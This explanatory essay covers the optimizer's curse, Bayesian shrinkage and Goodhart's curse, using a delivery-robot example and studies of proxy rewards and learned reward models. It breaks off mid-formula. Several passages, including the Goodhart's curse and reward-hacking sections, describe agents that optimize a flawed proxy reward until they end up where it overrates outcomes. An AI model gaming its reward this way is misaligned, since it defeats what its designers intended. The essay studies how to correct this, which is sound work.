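# The Optimizer's Curse as a Bayesian Reason for Pessimism about Proxy Rewards

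## What does it mean to treat a reward function as uncertain?

The optimizer's curse is the tendency of the option with the highest estimated value to turn out worse than its estimate. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described it for decision analysis, where an analyst scores rival projects and recommends the highest-scoring one. They proposed correcting for it by combining each estimate with what the analyst knew beforehand. Artificial agents have the same problem because they also rank their options by a score. This score comes from a reward function, which usually only approximates what the designers want.

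A reward function assigns a number to each state of the world that an agent can reach. It is one part of a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of an agent's task. The other parts are the states, the actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and the number of steps the agent has. A policy is a rule for choosing an action at each step, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected sum of rewards. A person has to supply the reward function. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) points out that the model defines optimal behavior once this function is in place but does not explain where it comes from.

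Suppose Alice, an engineer, builds a delivery robot. She expects it to drive on dirt paths and lawns, so she gives it 100 points for a delivery, takes off 1 point per metre of dirt and takes off 3 per metre of grass. She trains a classifier to tell the two surfaces apart and tries the robot on grounds that have nothing else. It drives well. Then she sends it to a campus with a gravel yard. The classifier has no category for gravel and labels it dirt. The robot has three routes to the door:

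- 60 metres of dirt, which scores 40
- 20 metres of dirt and 20 of lawn, which scores 20
- 20 metres of dirt and 20 of gravel, which scores 60

A robot that takes its reward function literally crosses the gravel. Would Alice have wanted that? Her reward function does not settle the question, since she never thought about gravel. If she would charge for it as she charges for dirt, the route really is worth 60 to her. If stones jam the wheels and she would charge 5 points a metre, it is worth −20. (The story is a tame version of one that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tell, in which the robot drives into lava.)

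Alice's function is a proxy reward, which is the function the agent actually has in place of the one the designer intended. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) describes two ways proxies arise. Some designers write the function by hand, as Alice did, and others have a system learn it from human feedback, which may be noisy, inconsistent, or dependent on context. Developers of language models often use the second method. People compare pairs of answers, a separate reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the developers train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

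*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses Pan and colleagues' classification of the ways a proxy reward can be wrong. In a misweighting error, the designer includes the right considerations but weights them wrongly, as if Alice had set the penalty for grass too high. In an ontological error, the designer measures the wrong thing as a stand-in for the right one. In a scope error, the measure covers too small a part of the world, as is roughly the case with the gravel yard.

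### The proxy as evidence

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose treating the designed reward function as an observation of what the designer wants, rather than as the definition of the task. Researchers had already inferred rewards from demonstrations and from people's answers to comparison questions. A written reward function is also evidence, because what people write depends on what they want.

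A proxy reward is evidence about what the designer wants, and its interpretation depends on the setting in which she wrote it. The assumption is that a designer is more likely to write a given proxy the better the behavior it produces, by her true standard, in the environment she had in mind. The agent starts with a prior probability for each candidate reward function, assigned before it takes the proxy into account. It then applies Bayes' rule, multiplying each prior probability by the probability that a designer with that intention would have written this proxy. Rescaling the results so that they add up to one gives the posterior.

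Suppose the robot starts with a 50 percent probability that Alice cares about lawns. A designer who cares would write a grass penalty 90 percent of the time, and one who doesn't would write it 10 percent of the time. When the robot sees the penalty in Alice's reward function, its probability that she cares rises to 90 percent.

The test grounds had no gravel, so a designer who hates gravel and one who is happy with it would have watched the same good driving and been equally likely to write this function. Seeing the function therefore doesn't change the odds the robot gives to each designer. The robot ends up fairly sure about grass and unsure about gravel, as it should be.

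For learned rewards, the distribution has other sources. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) treats the reward of a language model's answer as a random variable instead of a fixed number. One source of the distribution is a deep ensemble, a group of separately trained reward models whose disagreement is used to measure uncertainty. Training still needs a single number for each answer, and the paper shows that under one standard probabilistic reading of reinforcement learning, uncertainty raises that number. So an agent can hold a distribution over rewards without being cautious, because caution depends on how the agent uses the distribution.

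### Values, estimates and reliability

The true value of an action, μ, is what the action is worth under the reward the designer intended. The estimate, V, is the action's value computed from the proxy. For the gravel route, V is 60, but μ might be 60, −20 or something else. The menu is the set of actions or plans the agent chooses from, here the three routes.

Before estimating an action's value, the agent has some idea of what actions of this sort are worth. The prior mean m is the value it expects on average, and the prior variance τ² measures how widely true values spread around m. The error variance σ² measures how far the estimate tends to fall from the true value. An estimate's reliability depends on how small σ² is compared with τ². A typical error of 10 points hardly matters if the true values of routes differ by hundreds of points, but it hides the differences if they are only one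 or two points.

If the prior and the errors both follow the normal distribution (the bell curve), and the errors average out to zero, Bayes' rule gives a simple formula for the posterior mean, the expected true value once the agent has combined its prior with the estimate:

$$m + k(V - m), \qquad k = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}$$

The shrinkage factor k is how far the agent moves from the prior mean m toward the estimate, as a fraction of the distance between them. It ranges from 0, when the estimate is uninformative and the agent keeps m, to 1, when the estimate is perfect and the agent adopts it unchanged.

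Suppose the true values of the robot's delivery routes average 30 with a standard deviation of 20, so m = 30 and τ² = 400. The robot's estimates for dirt and grass have a typical error of 10 points, so σ² = 100. For gravel, the typical error is 40 points, so σ² = 1,600, because the only evidence in favor of gravel is its resemblance to dirt according to a classifier trained without any gravel.

| Route | V | σ² | k | Posterior mean |
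|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirt | 40 | 100 | 0.8 | 38 |
| Lawn | 20 | 100 | 0.8 | 22 |
| Gravel | 60 | 1,600 | 0.2 | 36 |

The gravel route falls from first place to second. The lawn route rises a little, because shrinkage moves estimates toward the prior mean, raising low ones and lowering high ones. Pessimism means scoring an action below its estimate, and further below when the estimate is less reliable, whatever the reason. By that definition, the robot is pessimistic about gravel, which loses 24 points, and only slightly pessimistic about dirt, which loses 2.

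### Risk aversion and ambiguity aversion

"Whatever the reason" includes reasons unrelated to error in the estimates, such as risk aversion. A risk-averse person might take 50 dollars for sure over a fair coin flip for 100 dollars or nothing, even though the odds are known and both options are worth 50 dollars on average. Economists usually explain this by saying that each extra dollar is worth less to the person than the last. If x dollars are worth √x to the person, the sure 50 is worth about 7.1 and the coin flip is worth half of √100, which is 5. An agent that maximizes expected reward is not risk-averse about reward itself. If Alice thinks a wrecked robot is much worse than a late parcel, the points should already reflect that.

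Ambiguity aversion is about unknown odds. The classic example comes from *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961). Urn I holds 100 balls, red and black, in an unknown ratio. Urn II holds 50 of each. You win $100 if you draw the color you bet on. Ellsberg found that most people don't care which color they bet on within either urn, but they prefer to draw from Urn II whichever color they bet on.

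No set of probabilities fits those choices. Someone who acts on probabilities and prefers Urn II for red must think the chance of red in Urn I is below one half. By the same reasoning, they must think the chance of black in Urn I is below one half. But every ball is red or black, so the two chances must add up to one, which is impossible if both are below one half.

This was awkward for the theory of Leonard Savage, a statistician whose axioms of rational choice imply that a person's bets always reveal a consistent set of probabilities. Ellsberg's evidence was informal. He posed the gambles as hypothetical questions, and a minority instead preferred Urn I for both colors. Still, some of the people he asked, including Savage by his account, stood by their choices after he showed them the conflict with the axioms. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, define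 ambiguity aversion as a preference for bets with known probabilities over ambiguous ones. They report that experimenters have since confirmed the typical choices in Ellsberg's companion problem, which uses one urn and three colors.

Ellsberg thought that people were responding to the quality of their information: how much they had, how reliable it was, and whether it all agreed. The pattern stayed about the same when people got a little more information by first drawing two balls from Urn I, one red and one black. He also held that this judgment of quality cannot be a judgment about probabilities, because then it would just change the probabilities, and people would go on maximizing expected value with the new ones.

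### Two reasons for the same choice

That last remark distinguishes ambiguity aversion from the optimizer's curse. In the gravel yard, the robot has good information about the dirt route and poor information about the gravel route, and it takes the dirt route even though the proxy scores gravel 20 points higher. To a reader of Ellsberg, this looks like ambiguity aversion.

The diagnosis would be right for some robots. The planner that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built judges a path by the worst case among reward functions sampled from its posterior. The planner in *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) penalizes variance in reward or uses the minimum reward. If the sample includes a reward function that assigns −20 to the gravel route, a worst-case planner avoids the gravel almost regardless of how unlikely that function is.

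The robot in the table has no rule of that kind. It ranks routes by expected true value and ignores the spread around that value. It avoids the gravel because 36 is less than 38, and it would cross the yard if those numbers were reversed. Unreliability affects its choice only by changing the expected value, which is the effect that Ellsberg set aside.

Unreliability should lower the expected value of a high-scoring route because, in any large set of options, some estimates come out too high, and those collect at the top of the ranking. The least reliable estimates have the largest errors, so they are overrepresented there. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an online reference article on AI alignment, applies this to proxy rewards, arguing that an agent that pushes hard on a proxy will tend to end up where the proxy exceeds the true values, especially where those values were learned badly. This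 can happen without any bad intentions, and the agent can correct for it without disliking the unknown.

A person with no view about the colors in Ellsberg's urns values either bet at an even chance of 100 dollars. Neither estimate is inflated, so someone who still pays extra for Urn II must have a reason other than correcting an overestimate.

It matters which of the two is at work, because different kinds of argument apply to each. The robot's discount on gravel depends on m, τ² and σ², which are factual claims about how good routes usually are and how far the proxy tends to miss. Alice can check them against a record of deliveries. If the typical error on gravel turns out to be 10 points rather than 40, k rises to 0.8, the posterior mean of the gravel route rises to 54, and a robot that wants the best expected delivery should take that route.

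Ambiguity aversion also has less effect as information improves. But one cannot learn from a delivery record how much expected value one *ought* to give up for better-known odds. Somebody has to choose that amount, and caution can mean missing good outcomes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that their cautious robot would avoid an unforeseen pot of gold as well as the lava.

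## Why does the action with the highest proxy reward disappoint?

Suppose the delivery robot has three routes that are each worth 30 points to Alice, and its estimates of them are right on average, with a typical error of 10 points. But the robot takes the route with the highest estimate, and the highest of three such estimates averages 38.5. Alice gets 30 points whichever route it takes, so on average she gets 8.5 points less than the robot predicted.

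Smith and Winkler proved a general version of this. They assume that each estimate is unbiased, meaning that if the robot could estimate the same route many times with fresh errors, the estimates would average out to the route's true value. Write i for the action the agent chooses, which has the highest estimate, and j for the action that is truly best. The two may be the same action. Then:

$$V_i - \mu_i \;\ge\; V_i - \mu_j \;\ge\; V_j - \mu_j$$

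The left-hand side is the disappointment, the amount by which the chosen action falls short of its estimate. The first step replaces μ_i with μ_j. Action j is truly best, so μ_j is at least as large as μ_i, and subtracting it cannot give a larger result. The second step replaces V_i with V_j, which cannot be higher because the agent chose i for having the highest estimate. The right-hand side is then the error in the estimate of j, which averages zero, so the average disappointment is at least zero.

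The error in the estimate of i does not average zero, because the errors help determine which action i is. An action is more likely to be chosen if its estimate is too high. The true values alone determine which action is j, so the error in its estimate does average zero.

The average disappointment is zero only if the agent is certain to choose j, and it is positive if errors sometimes push another action to the top. Ben-Haim (2019) sets out the proof in this form in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. The proof assumes only that the estimates are unbiased, so the errors need not be normal, independent or equally large.

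One can also add up what the two steps give away:

$$V_i - \mu_i = (V_j - \mu_j) + (V_i - V_j) + (\mu_j - \mu_i)$$

The first bracket averages zero, so the expected disappointment is the average amount by which the winning estimate exceeds the estimate for the truly best action, plus the average true value the agent loses by not choosing that action. In the example with three equal routes, the agent loses no true value, so all 8.5 points come from the gap between the estimates.

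### How large is the shortfall?

Smith and Winkler calculated the disappointment when all the true values are equal and the errors are normal, independent and equally large. Ben-Haim reproduces their figures. They measure disappointment in standard deviations of the estimate, so if the typical error is 10 points, a disappointment of 0.85 means 8.5 points.

| Number of options | Expected disappointment |
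|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 1.03 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 7 | 1.35 |
| 10 | 1.54 |

Each extra option adds less to the expected disappointment than the one before. With normal errors and many options, the disappointment grows roughly as √(2 ln n), where n is the number of options. This is because the chance that a normal error exceeds z standard deviations falls roughly like e^(−z²/2). The largest of n errors tends to lie near the level that one error in n exceeds, and setting e^(−z²/2) equal to 1/n gives z = √(2 ln n). The formula overestimates the disappointment when there are few options. It gives 2.15 standard deviations for ten options, where the true figure is 1.54, and 5.26 for a million options, where the true figure is about 4.86. Going from ten options to a million therefore multiplies the disappointment by only about three, but it can grow much faster if extreme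 errors are more common than in a normal distribution.

Equal true values are the worst case for disappointment, since even perfect estimates could not tell the options apart. Smith and Winkler also looked at three options with true values −Δ, 0 and +Δ, again with a standard error of one. The numbers they printed for this case in 2006 were wrong. Tim Nieman of Geomatrix Consultants pointed out the problem, and Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, published new ones:

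| Δ | Disappointment, corrected | As printed in 2006 | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 50% |
| 1.0 | 0.54 | 0.22 | 73% |
| 2.0 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 92% |
| 3.0 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 98% |

The disappointment still shrinks as the gaps between options grow, but far more slowly than the paper suggested. When neighboring options differ by one standard error, the agent should expect to fall short by more than half a standard error. Readers can still come across the old numbers because Ben-Haim's 2019 notes reproduce the original page.

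The correction attributes the old figures to an unspecified error in the simulation. Those figures fit the middle term of the proof, V_i − μ_j, so the simulation may have compared the winning estimate with the true value of the best option instead of the chosen one. At Δ = 1, the middle option has the highest estimate about 22 percent of the time, for a loss of 1, and the worst option about 5 percent of the time, for a loss of 2. The average loss is therefore about 0.32, and adding it to the printed 0.22 gives 0.54.

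### Errors that move together

All these figures assume independent errors, but in practice estimates often share an input. Smith and Winkler mention an oil company comparing ways to develop a field. Every plan relies on the same guess about how much oil is there, so if the guess is too high, every plan looks better than it is.

Suppose two routes are each worth 30, and a robot is equally likely to estimate each one at 20 or 40. It picks the route with the higher estimate. If the errors are independent, there are four equally likely cases. In three of them, at least one estimate is 40, so the robot predicts 40 for the route it picks. In the fourth, both estimates are 20, so it predicts 20. Its average prediction is therefore 35, which is 5 more than either route is worth.

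Now suppose both estimates are always too high together or too low together. The robot predicts 40 half the time and 20 half the time, which averages to the true value of 30, so the expected disappointment is zero. If the errors always go in opposite directions, one route's estimate is always 40, and the robot's prediction is 10 points too high every time.

Shared errors are no smaller than independent ones. The robot with perfectly correlated estimates is still off by 10 points on every trip. But choosing the highest estimate does not increase this error, because all the estimates share it. If Alice sets the reward for a delivery at 100 when it should be 90, every route gains 10 points and the robot chooses the same route it would have chosen with the correct reward.

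### Does the agent choose badly?

When the three routes were equally good, the robot overestimated the value of its choice but lost nothing by choosing it. In the blog post *The optimizer's curse*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) emphasizes that the optimizer isn't necessarily making bad decisions, but that the naive estimate of their results is too high. If all the estimates are equally reliable and nothing else distinguishes the options, the option with the highest estimate is still the best bet.

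Choosing the action with the highest estimate can lead to a bad choice when some estimates are much noisier than others. Arbital gives an example with ten actions. Five are worth $10 each, and the agent's estimates of them have a standard error of $2. The other five are worth −$20 each, with a standard error of $100. All ten estimates are unbiased. The highest estimate among the good actions will average about $12, and the highest among the bad ones about $96, because the highest of five normal errors averages 1.16 standard deviations. An agent that takes the highest estimate will choose a bad action about 90 percent of the time, losing $20 when it expected a large gain.

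This is the gravel yard example with more routes. The agent's errors don't harm its choices if they are about equally large for every action, and they do the most harm when a few actions are much harder to estimate than the rest.

### The winner's curse

Oil companies ran into a similar problem before decision analysts described the optimizer's curse. In 1971, three petroleum engineers at Atlantic Richfield, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, tried to explain why companies kept earning poor returns on offshore drilling rights they had won at auction. The oil under a tract is worth about the same to every company, but each bids based on its own estimate. The highest bid tends to come from the company that overestimated the most, a problem economists call the winner's curse.

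An experiment in *I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize* found that the winner's curse gets worse when bidders are less certain what the item is worth and when there are more of them. Bidders' uncertainty corresponds to σ in the optimizer's curse, and the number of bidders corresponds to n.

Smith and Winkler use the term "postdecision surprise", which they took from Harrison and March (1984), for the realized value minus the estimate. A single surprise shows little, since even a well-estimated project can disappoint by chance. Over many decisions, these chance differences average out, but the selection effect remains.

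In an auction, many bidders estimate the value of the same item, and each sees only their own estimate. To correct for the curse, a bidder has to work out what winning would imply about the others' estimates, and how far to lower the bid depends on how the others bid. A robot making an ordinary choice between routes has all the estimates and no rivals. An auction winner who overestimates the item by $5 million may well pay some of the excess. The robot pays no price based on its estimates, so it loses nothing by overestimating three equally good routes.

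### From estimates to rewards

An agent with a proxy reward often chooses among whole plans, so the number of options grows quickly. Suppose the robot's trip has ten junctions with two equally good ways on from each, which gives 1,024 possible routes, and its estimate of each way has an independent error of 1 point. At each junction the robot takes the way that looks better and overestimates it by 0.56 points on average, so its prediction for the whole trip is on average 5.6 points too high.

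A whole route, made up of ten such estimates, has a standard error of about 3.2 points. If the errors of the 1,024 routes were independent, the overestimate would be about 10.3 points. The actual overestimate is smaller because routes share stretches of road, and therefore errors. Gelman, Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu studied this kind of repeated choice in a 2007 paper on decision trees, independently of Smith and Winkler. They found the same upward bias when an analyst picks the better-looking option at each branch and then averages over the branches.

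The agent doesn't need to list its options for this to happen. As Arbital points out, a system that improves a plan through small adjustments that each raise its score is also selecting from a large space. If the score is too high for some plans, the adjustments will tend to lead toward those plans.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI alignment, coined Arbital's name for the result, Goodhart's curse. The name combines the optimizer's curse with economist Charles Goodhart's law, usually stated as "once people make a measure their target, it stops being a good measure." In Arbital's example, IBM once paid programmers by the line of code, which gave them a reason to write more lines than the work required. Under the optimizer's curse, the chosen action can disappoint even when nobody is cheating. The curse also implies that a more capable agent will have more trouble, because it searches more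 plans and finds more places where the proxy is too high.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms that people group under Goodhart's law. The one that matches the optimizer's curse is the regressional kind, where the measure equals the goal plus random noise:

$$V = \mu + \text{error}$$

Selecting for a high V selects for both a high μ and a high error, so μ will predictably be lower than V. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the most fundamental of the effects, because it affects every inexact measure.

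It is also the mildest. Arbital credits Scott Garrabrant with observing that if the goal and the measure are both normally distributed and positively correlated, choosing the highest measure is still the best way to get a lot of the goal. For the robot's dirt and lawn routes, where k = 0.8, each extra point of proxy reward adds 0.8 points of expected true value. Alice gets less than the proxy reward indicated, but she keeps getting more as the robot searches harder. This is far less harmful than a machine that destroys what its designer cares about, and Arbital's article concedes that nobody has yet convincingly specified when Goodhart's curse applies.

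### Proxies that are biased from the start

The comparison with Smith and Winkler's analyst fails on one assumption, that the estimates are unbiased. Alice's function gives gravel the same penalty as dirt. If gravel wrecks the wheels, the function overrates every gravel route, even one the robot picks at random.

The theorem's two inequalities still hold when the estimates are biased, since they depend only on which action is truly best and which has the highest estimate. The last step changes because the average of V_j − μ_j is now the bias in the estimate of the truly best action, instead of zero. If the proxy leaves out a drawback, this bias is zero or positive, so the agent should still expect to be disappointed, possibly by much more than the tables above suggest. If the proxy leaves out a benefit of the best action, the bias is negative and the agent may be pleasantly surprised.

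Another difference between bias and noise is that more calculation can reduce noise but not bias. An estimate can be noisy because the calculation was rough, as when a consultant has $50,000 to spend on a question that would take millions to settle. But if the proxy is wrong about the gravel route, a robot doesn't correct the error by computing the proxy value to ten decimal places. The error is also the same on every trip, so it doesn't average out. Alice can treat it as random only in the sense that, before she learns about gravel, she doesn't know which way her function is wrong.

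Manheim and Garrabrant put this sort of failure in a different category, extremal Goodhart. A measure can track the goal well under ordinary conditions and fail in the unusual conditions that selection leads to. In one version, the designer fitted a relationship that was too simple but good enough in the range she observed. In another, the relationship itself changes. Their example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds its limit, so a given reading no longer implies the same damage.

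### False promises in data-driven decisions

Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, studied what Smith and Winkler call the optimizer's curse in research that learns a model from data, uses it to find the best policy, and then uses a model to estimate how good that policy is. They call it the "winner's curse". They searched ten years of *Management Science*, where Smith and Winkler's paper appeared, and found 875 papers. A language model screened the abstracts and kept 111, which the researchers read in full, keeping 55 as relevant. Of these, 53 used a model to estimate the policy's benefit, including 35 that used the same model the policy had been optimized against.

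A common remedy is to choose the policy with a model trained on half the data and score it with a model trained on the other half. This works if the errors are pure noise, because the second model's errors are then independent of the choice. Bastani and colleagues show that it can fail completely if the models are biased.

In the simplest example, the strength of a treatment runs from 0 to 1. The benefit rises steadily up to a strength of 0.99, then falls steeply to zero at 1. A straight line fits almost all of this curve well, with a typical error below 6 percent of the maximum benefit. But the line keeps rising, so the optimizer chooses a strength of 1, predicts 99.5 percent of the maximum benefit, and gets no benefit. A second sample of data produces the same line and prediction.

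A flexible model can go wrong too, because it needs some regularization, a penalty that keeps it from fitting noise. Bastani and colleagues imagine refugees in two cities, where a person's chance of getting a job depends on their skills and not on the city. Nearly all the data come from the second city, so there is little evidence on whether skills matter in both cities or only in that one. Because of the penalty, a regression attributes part of the effect to skills in both cities and part to skills in the second city alone. It therefore underestimates how much skills matter in the first city, and wrongly predicts that people with poor skills would do better there. A model trained on new data would split the effect in nearly the same way, so the error would remain.

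Bastani and colleagues tested this on a larger scale with a simulation modeled on the placement of refugees in the United States. Earlier studies had estimated that matching refugees to locations by algorithm would raise employment by 22 to 75 percent. In the simulation, which had 43 locations, a refugee's chance of finding a job depended partly on the person and partly on the place, but not on the combination of the two. Since every location was also full, no matching could raise expected employment. They trained models on 33,000 simulated refugees, optimized the placement of 1,000 others, and repeated the evaluation 250 times. Using the method from one of the earlier studies, they estimated gains of around 60 percent, although the true gain was zero.

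Retraining the models on resampled data didn't reliably reduce the bias. One type of model was as biased as before, and another's bias was somewhat smaller but still large. A third lost most of its bias in this version of the simulation but not in others. An estimate based only on the actual outcomes of refugees whom the algorithm would have sent where they in fact went was unbiased, but too noisy to support a conclusion.

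The simulation shows that this way of evaluating placement algorithms would report success whether or not they work. It doesn't show that the real algorithms fail. Bastani and colleagues sent their criticism to the teams behind the earlier studies before publishing it. One team then produced estimates that don't rely on a model, and Bastani and colleagues accept these estimates as rigorous evidence of real gains.

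They think the risk is greatest with a moderate amount of data, which is enough to make a model look accurate and stable on average but too little to check it in the rare cases that an optimizer selects. A learned reward model can easily predict people's preferences well on the answers they rated and still be wrong about the unusual answers that score highest. Scoring those answers with a second reward model helps only if it doesn't share the first one's mistakes, and it probably will share them if both models' training data lacked such answers.

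## How does Bayesian shrinkage remove the bias?

Smith and Winkler's remedy combines the agent's estimates with what the agent believed about actions of this sort before it estimated any of them. This prior belief is a different kind of evidence from the estimates, whereas a second reward model adds more of the same kind. The agent then ranks its actions by posterior mean and uses the posterior mean as its forecast.

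In the normal case the posterior mean is m + k(V − m), the formula from the gravel yard. To derive it, take each possible true value μ and multiply its prior probability by the probability of getting the estimate V if μ were the truth. Up to a constant, the product is

$$e^{-(\mu-m)^2/2\tau^2}\times e^{-(V-\mu)^2/2\sigma^2}$$

This is largest where (μ − m)²/τ² + (V − μ)²/σ² is smallest. Setting the derivative to zero gives

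$$\frac{\mu-m}{\tau^2}=\frac{V-\mu}{\sigma^2}\quad\Rightarrow\quad \mu=\frac{\sigma^2 m+\tau^2 V}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}=m+k(V-m)$$

The exponents of the prior and the likelihood add up to a quadratic in μ, so the posterior is another normal curve. Its peak, which is also its mean, is the average of m and V weighted by 1/τ² and 1/σ². Its variance is kσ², which is less than the σ² of the estimate alone.

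### Why the disappointment goes away

Write V for the whole list of estimates and μ̂_i for the posterior mean of action i given that list. The agent chooses the action i with the highest μ̂_i. Once V is fixed, so is the choice, and by the definition of a posterior mean

$$E[\mu_i-\hat\mu_i \mid V]=0$$

for the chosen action as for any other. The expected shortfall is zero for every possible V, so it is also zero on average over all of them.

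The optimizer's curse theorem holds the true values fixed and averages over the errors in the estimates. But an agent that has to choose knows its estimates and not the true values, so Bayesian shrinkage holds the estimates fixed and averages over the true values. Smith and Winkler call this "proper conditioning", and it is why shrinkage removes the bias.

The proof doesn't depend on the agent picking the *highest* posterior mean. An agent that picked the lowest one, or chose alphabetically, would also on average get what it forecast. The proof doesn't require normal distributions or independent errors either. It does require the true values and the errors to vary as the agent assumes, so expected disappointment is guaranteed to be zero only under the agent's own prior, which may be wrong.

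A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a blog post about Smith and Winkler's paper, objected that the adjustment only produces new estimates, so the agent might face the same problem again. The problem does not recur, because the shrunken forecasts don't average out to each option's true value as the original estimates do. For delivery routes with m = 30 and k = 0.8, the estimates for a route truly worth 60 average 60, but the shrunken forecasts average only 54. For a route truly worth nothing, the forecasts average 6. The agent accepts these errors because it can't tell which routes are worth 60. It can see which routes it has forecast at 54, and those are worth 54 on average.

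### Three options

Suppose an agent has three actions, with m = 0 and τ = σ = 1, so k is one half. Both the true values and the errors vary, so the estimates have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of three normal draws is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning estimate averages about 1.20. The winner's true value averages half of that, 0.60.

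An agent that takes its estimates literally expects 1.20 but gets 0.60, while an agent that shrinks them correctly expects 0.60. Both choose the same action here because halving all three estimates doesn't change their order, so the first agent's only mistake is overestimating its gain. Shrinkage can change the order when some estimates are less reliable than others. Choosing by noisy estimates is well worth doing in this example, since an agent that chose at random would average zero and one that could see the true values would average 0.85.

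In general, if the expected disappointment in the table for n equally good options is c_n, the naive agent's disappointment is

$$c_n\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}}$$

When τ = 0, every action has the same true value and the formula gives a disappointment of c_n times σ, the worst case from that table. As τ grows, the differences between the actions' true values become much larger than the errors, and the disappointment goes to zero.

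### An agent with no dislike of uncertainty

The agent that shrinks its estimates is neutral to both risk and ambiguity. It maximizes expected true value and has only replaced a bad forecast of that value with a better one.

An agent that shrinks its estimates is indifferent between an action known to be worth exactly 1 and an action with an estimate of 2 and k = 0.5, because the uncertain action has a posterior mean of 1. Its posterior standard deviation is 0.71. If the estimate were 2.1 instead, the agent would take the uncertain action for an expected gain of 0.05. A risk-averse agent would require a larger expected gain to give up the certain action, and so would an ambiguity-averse agent that regarded the odds on the uncertain action as unknown. The shrinking agent averages over its doubts about the odds and ranks actions by posterior mean, regardless of posterior variance.

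Shrinkage also raises estimates that are below the prior mean, as it did for the lawn route, and it raises them more when they are less reliable. This suggests that shrinkage is not a penalty for uncertainty, which would be expected to lower an action's score when the agent knows little about it. Shrinkage looks like pessimism because we focus on the action with the highest estimate, which is usually above the prior mean and is therefore lowered.

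### Does a longer menu call for more shrinkage?

With ten actions instead of three in the same example, the winning estimate averages about 2.18 and its true value about 1.09, so the naive agent's disappointment grows from 0.60 to 1.09. A careful agent still uses k = 1/2 when it has more options. Its correction is larger only because the winning estimate is farther from the prior mean.

The statistician Philip Dawid pointed out in 1994 that a Bayesian posterior already takes all the data into account, so it is the same whether the analyst chose a quantity in advance or chose it because it came out highest. Classical statistics requires an adjustment for the selection. Dawid didn't think the Bayesian analysis was illogical, but he suspected that convenient priors build in more knowledge than people really have.

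Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection "Paradox" of Dawid's*, checked this by simulating groups of ten drugs, with true effects drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and measurements with an error variance of 4, so that k is 0.2. In 500 groups he picked one drug at random, and in another 500 he picked the drug with the highest measurement. The selected drugs had higher measurements and larger true effects on average. But the slope of the line relating true effect to measurement was 0.19 for the random drugs and 0.20 for the selected ones, a difference due to chance. A drug measured at 3 has a true effect of about 0.6 on average, whether it was picked at random or because it had the highest measurement in its group.

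In a later blog post, *Dawid's Selection Paradox* (2013), Senn explains why the other nine don't matter. Someone who states the prior exactly, including its mean, variance and normal shape, claims to know as much as if they had already measured thousands of drugs with enormous samples. In his simulations, samples of 10 or 100 true values gave a poor picture of the distribution they came from, and even 1,000 gave only a fair one. Nine more noisy measurements add almost nothing to the knowledge already assumed in the prior.

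But the result depends on each estimate belonging to a different action. Senn's counterexample is a researcher who takes 200 measurements of a single treatment, splits them at random into ten batches of 20, and reports only the highest batch average. Suppose the delivery robot similarly scores one route ten times, with a fresh error of 10 points each, and keeps only the top score. For a route worth 30, that score averages about 45. A high score for one of ten different routes is some evidence that the route is good, whereas the top score of ten tries at the same route would be high anyway. The robot should use the average of all ten scores. If it has only the top one, it should apply Bayes' rule to the fact that this was the highest of ten.

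The distinction matters to companies that test changes to their products. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, considers a company that tests many changes, launches those that pass some criterion, and wants to estimate their effects. With a good prior, the company needs no extra correction for selection. It does need one if it tests a single change many times and estimates the effect only from the tests that passed. Yekutieli (2008), in *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters*, credits Mandel and Rinott with the same finding for experiments that count successes. If the analyst looks only at experiments with two or more successes, this selection affects the Bayesian answer when every experiment has the same chance of success, but not when each has its own.

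### Learning the prior from the menu

After presenting the Bayesian solution, Ben-Haim reasonably asks where the probability distributions should come from, since few agents have measured thousands of similar actions. One answer is to learn the prior from the options being compared, in which case the estimate for each option does depend on the others.

Senn's version is a hierarchical model, which puts a prior on the prior. The drugs belong to one chemical class, and the researcher is unsure how good the class is. Suppose class averages vary around 0, and individual drugs vary around their class average. The total variance of the true effects is 1, and the error variance is one half. The best drug measures 3, and the others average 1. A researcher with the simple prior forecasts 2 for the best drug, however many others there are. If all drugs in a class have the same true effect, Senn's formula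 gives 1.6 when there is one other drug, 1.27 when there are four, and 1.01 when there are 99. The forecast falls because the other measurements are evidence that much of the 3 was luck.

The other drugs can also raise the forecast. If three quarters of the variance lies within classes and there are 99 other drugs, the forecast is 2.19. Those 99 drugs average 1, so the class is better than the researcher had reason to expect, which raises the forecast for its best member. In both cases, the forecast depends on the drug's own measurement and those of the other drugs, not on the fact that it ranked first.

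James–Stein shrinkage, named after the statisticians Willard James and Charles Stein, needs no prior at all. If n estimates have independent normal errors with the same known variance, one can shrink each toward the average estimate, V̄, with

$$\hat k = 1-\frac{(n-3)\,\sigma^2}{\sum_i (V_i-\bar V)^2}$$

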